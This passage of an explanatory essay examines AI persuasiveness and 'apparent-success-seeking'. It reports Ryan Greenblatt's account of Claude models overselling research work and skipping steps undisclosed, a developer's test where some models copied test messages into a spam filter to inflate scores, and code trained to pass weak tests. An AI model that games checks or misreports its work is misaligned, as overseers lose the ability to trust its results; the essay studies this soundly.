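The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Further coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

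The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and participants rated the strength of its arguments about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale.

The models' knowledge was unchanged, but they seemed less impressive because their answers contained fewer claims. The lower rating may be justified, because a case with 12 claims may be weaker than one with 37. However, participants could hardly tell whether the claims were true. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling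 that they had learned a lot.

Participants' behaviour also changed. In another part of the study, each participant could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

But when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

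Repeated conversations don't always shift people's views much. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italians discussed a topic such as climate change with the same model once a week for four weeks. Their convictions stayed fairly stable, though people who trusted AI more were more open to changing their minds. The study's website offered participants ready-made challenges to the model, including "Are you sure about what you wrote?", which may have made them more critical. The title's "only" is too strong, because the study relied on people's own reports of how far their opinions changed and had no comparison group that went without a conversation, so it can't rule out smaller effects on everyone else.

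All these political experiments measure changes of opinion, and most policy questions have no agreed answer. The experiments show that people find AI convincing and are bad at spotting its false claims, but not that people would misjudge a sales report whose totals they could check.

### Work that looks finished

Agents can also mislead people in how they present their work. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that current models often oversell what they have done, especially on large tasks that are hard to check. He calls this *apparent-success-seeking*, behaviour that makes work look successful without making it successful.

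His evidence comes mainly from using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When he gave Opus 4.5 a small research project that involved reproducing a published paper, it often skipped substantial parts and didn't mention this in its output. Its reports tended to contain long lists of completed steps, sometimes with tick marks. When he asked whether it had followed the full instructions, it typically answered at once that it hadn't. Other AI systems that reviewed the work sometimes accepted the write-up as accurate, even when he had told them which kind of cheating to look for.

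Those are one expert's observations, and he gives no rates. He also makes the stronger claim that models are improving faster at making their work seem good than at making it good. Testing that would require tracking both apparent and actual quality over time, and he measured neither. His view that poor training incentives on hard-to-check tasks are the main cause is also an inference, though it fits the simple rating model.

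Greenblatt often runs agents for a long time on very difficult work, and he expects these problems to be much rarer when a person works closely with an agent on ordinary programming. He doesn't think the models are deliberately sabotaging his work. He gave a 70% chance that the specific problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, but he expected similar behaviour to persist on work where even experts disagree about quality.

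A developer later tried to measure the behaviour with a small test, asking four models to improve a spam filter by adding about ten new examples to its instructions. The models could see the filter's test messages, so copying them into the instructions would raise the score without making the filter better at catching new spam.

| Model | Runs with copied test messages | Copying disclosed |
|---|---|---|
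| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 20 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 20 | 2 of 11 |
| Qwen3-coder | 15 of 20 | 0 of 15 |

After the developer complained about the copying, Qwen3-coder copied test messages again in 4 of its 15 cases. The test covers only one task and some fairly old models, so it can't show how common the behaviour is, but copying isn't universal, since two models never did it.

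The developer also proposed a more general measure:

apparent-success gap = score on the check a user would look at − score on a stricter check

If the improved filter caught 95% of the original test messages and 80% of new ones, the gap would be 15 percentage points. The experiment counted copied messages but didn't run the filters, so it didn't measure this gap.

Some evaluations already make similar comparisons. METR, for example, compared automatic test results with maintainers' reviews of the same code. But an agent can produce a gap between the two without trying to, for example by writing untidy code that passes the tests. To show that the agent was seeking apparent success, researchers would also need evidence such as undisclosed copying.

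### Three replies

A defender of AI might say that persuasion itself takes ability. The experiments support this, because the slowed-down AI matched coached debaters, and few people could produce 37 relevant claims in a short conversation. Anyone who sees intelligence in such a performance has some basis for doing so.

Persuasiveness is the ability to argue a case, and debaters can argue whichever side they are given. In the quiz, Claude used that ability to raise accuracy by 12 points and to lower it by 15. A persuasive answer is therefore evidence that a system can argue well, but much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

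Another reply is that training for persuasion might still reward correctness, because accurate evidence also persuades people. The quiz gives this some support, since Claude and the human persuaders both succeeded far more often with right answers than with wrong ones. On questions whose answers were known at the time, people sided with Claude in 94.0% of cases when it argued for the truth and 40.0% when it argued against it. For human persuaders, the figures were 89.8% and 28.2%. If a persuader is equally likely to argue either way, an answer that people accept from Claude is right 70% of the time, and one they accept from a person is right 76% of the time. People's approval is therefore evidence that an answer is right in both cases, but it is weaker evidence when the persuader is more skilled.

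The political experiments also suggest that a company could insist on accuracy without giving up much persuasion, because false claims weren't more persuasive than true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues trained the open-source models differently, which raised accuracy by 4.9 points with no loss of persuasiveness. But the company has to check the facts itself, because listeners are persuaded by false claims about as much as by true ones and so don't push it to be accurate.

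The strongest reply is that companies now train models on tasks that software can check. If a proof checker or a good set of tests determines the reward, a persuasive explanation does not increase it, so b in the rating formula is zero. The models that Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness behaved as this reply implies, though the criticism of their code makes that result less certain too.

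An automatic check helps only if it is thorough. When Wen and colleagues trained a model to write programs, they used no human ratings. They rewarded code for passing the two simplest tests, and this training produced convincing but faulty programs. Weak tests, like hurried human judges, can reward faulty work because they check too little of it.

It is also unclear how well the benefit carries over to other work. A model that learns to get proofs right may reason better in general and give better answers to business questions. But people, or models that imitate people, still determine the rewards for those answers, so the incentive to sound right remains.

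### How much persuasion could explain

Persuasion plays no part in a result that software checks completely. GPT-6 Astra's formal proofs of Erdős conjectures would have passed the proof checker however badly the model had explained them.

When people could check the work but don't, an audit can show the maximum number of mistaken approvals that persuasion could explain. If the analyst's board is happy with 95 of 100 reports but an audit finds that only 80 are right, the board has approved between 15 and 20 wrong reports. Persuasive writing may explain only some of these approvals, because a busy board can also miss errors in an unpersuasive report. People can also misjudge AI without anyone trying to persuade them, as the developers in METR's first trial did when they thought it had made them faster.

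When nobody can check a piece of work, such as advice on which brand to buy, its rating could reflect almost any mixture of quality and presentation. Researchers could still estimate b, the effect of presentation, by writing the same recommendation in a plain style and a polished one and randomly assigning each judge one version. If the polished version scored 20 points higher, they would know how much the polish affected these judges, but not whether the recommendation was good.

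Some of this work can be checked later. The quiz included questions about the weather and the economy that had no answer yet when people took it, and Schoenegger and colleagues scored them two weeks later. A company can similarly record an agent's sales predictions and compare them with the accounts a year later, when people are less likely to be swayed by how well the agent argued.
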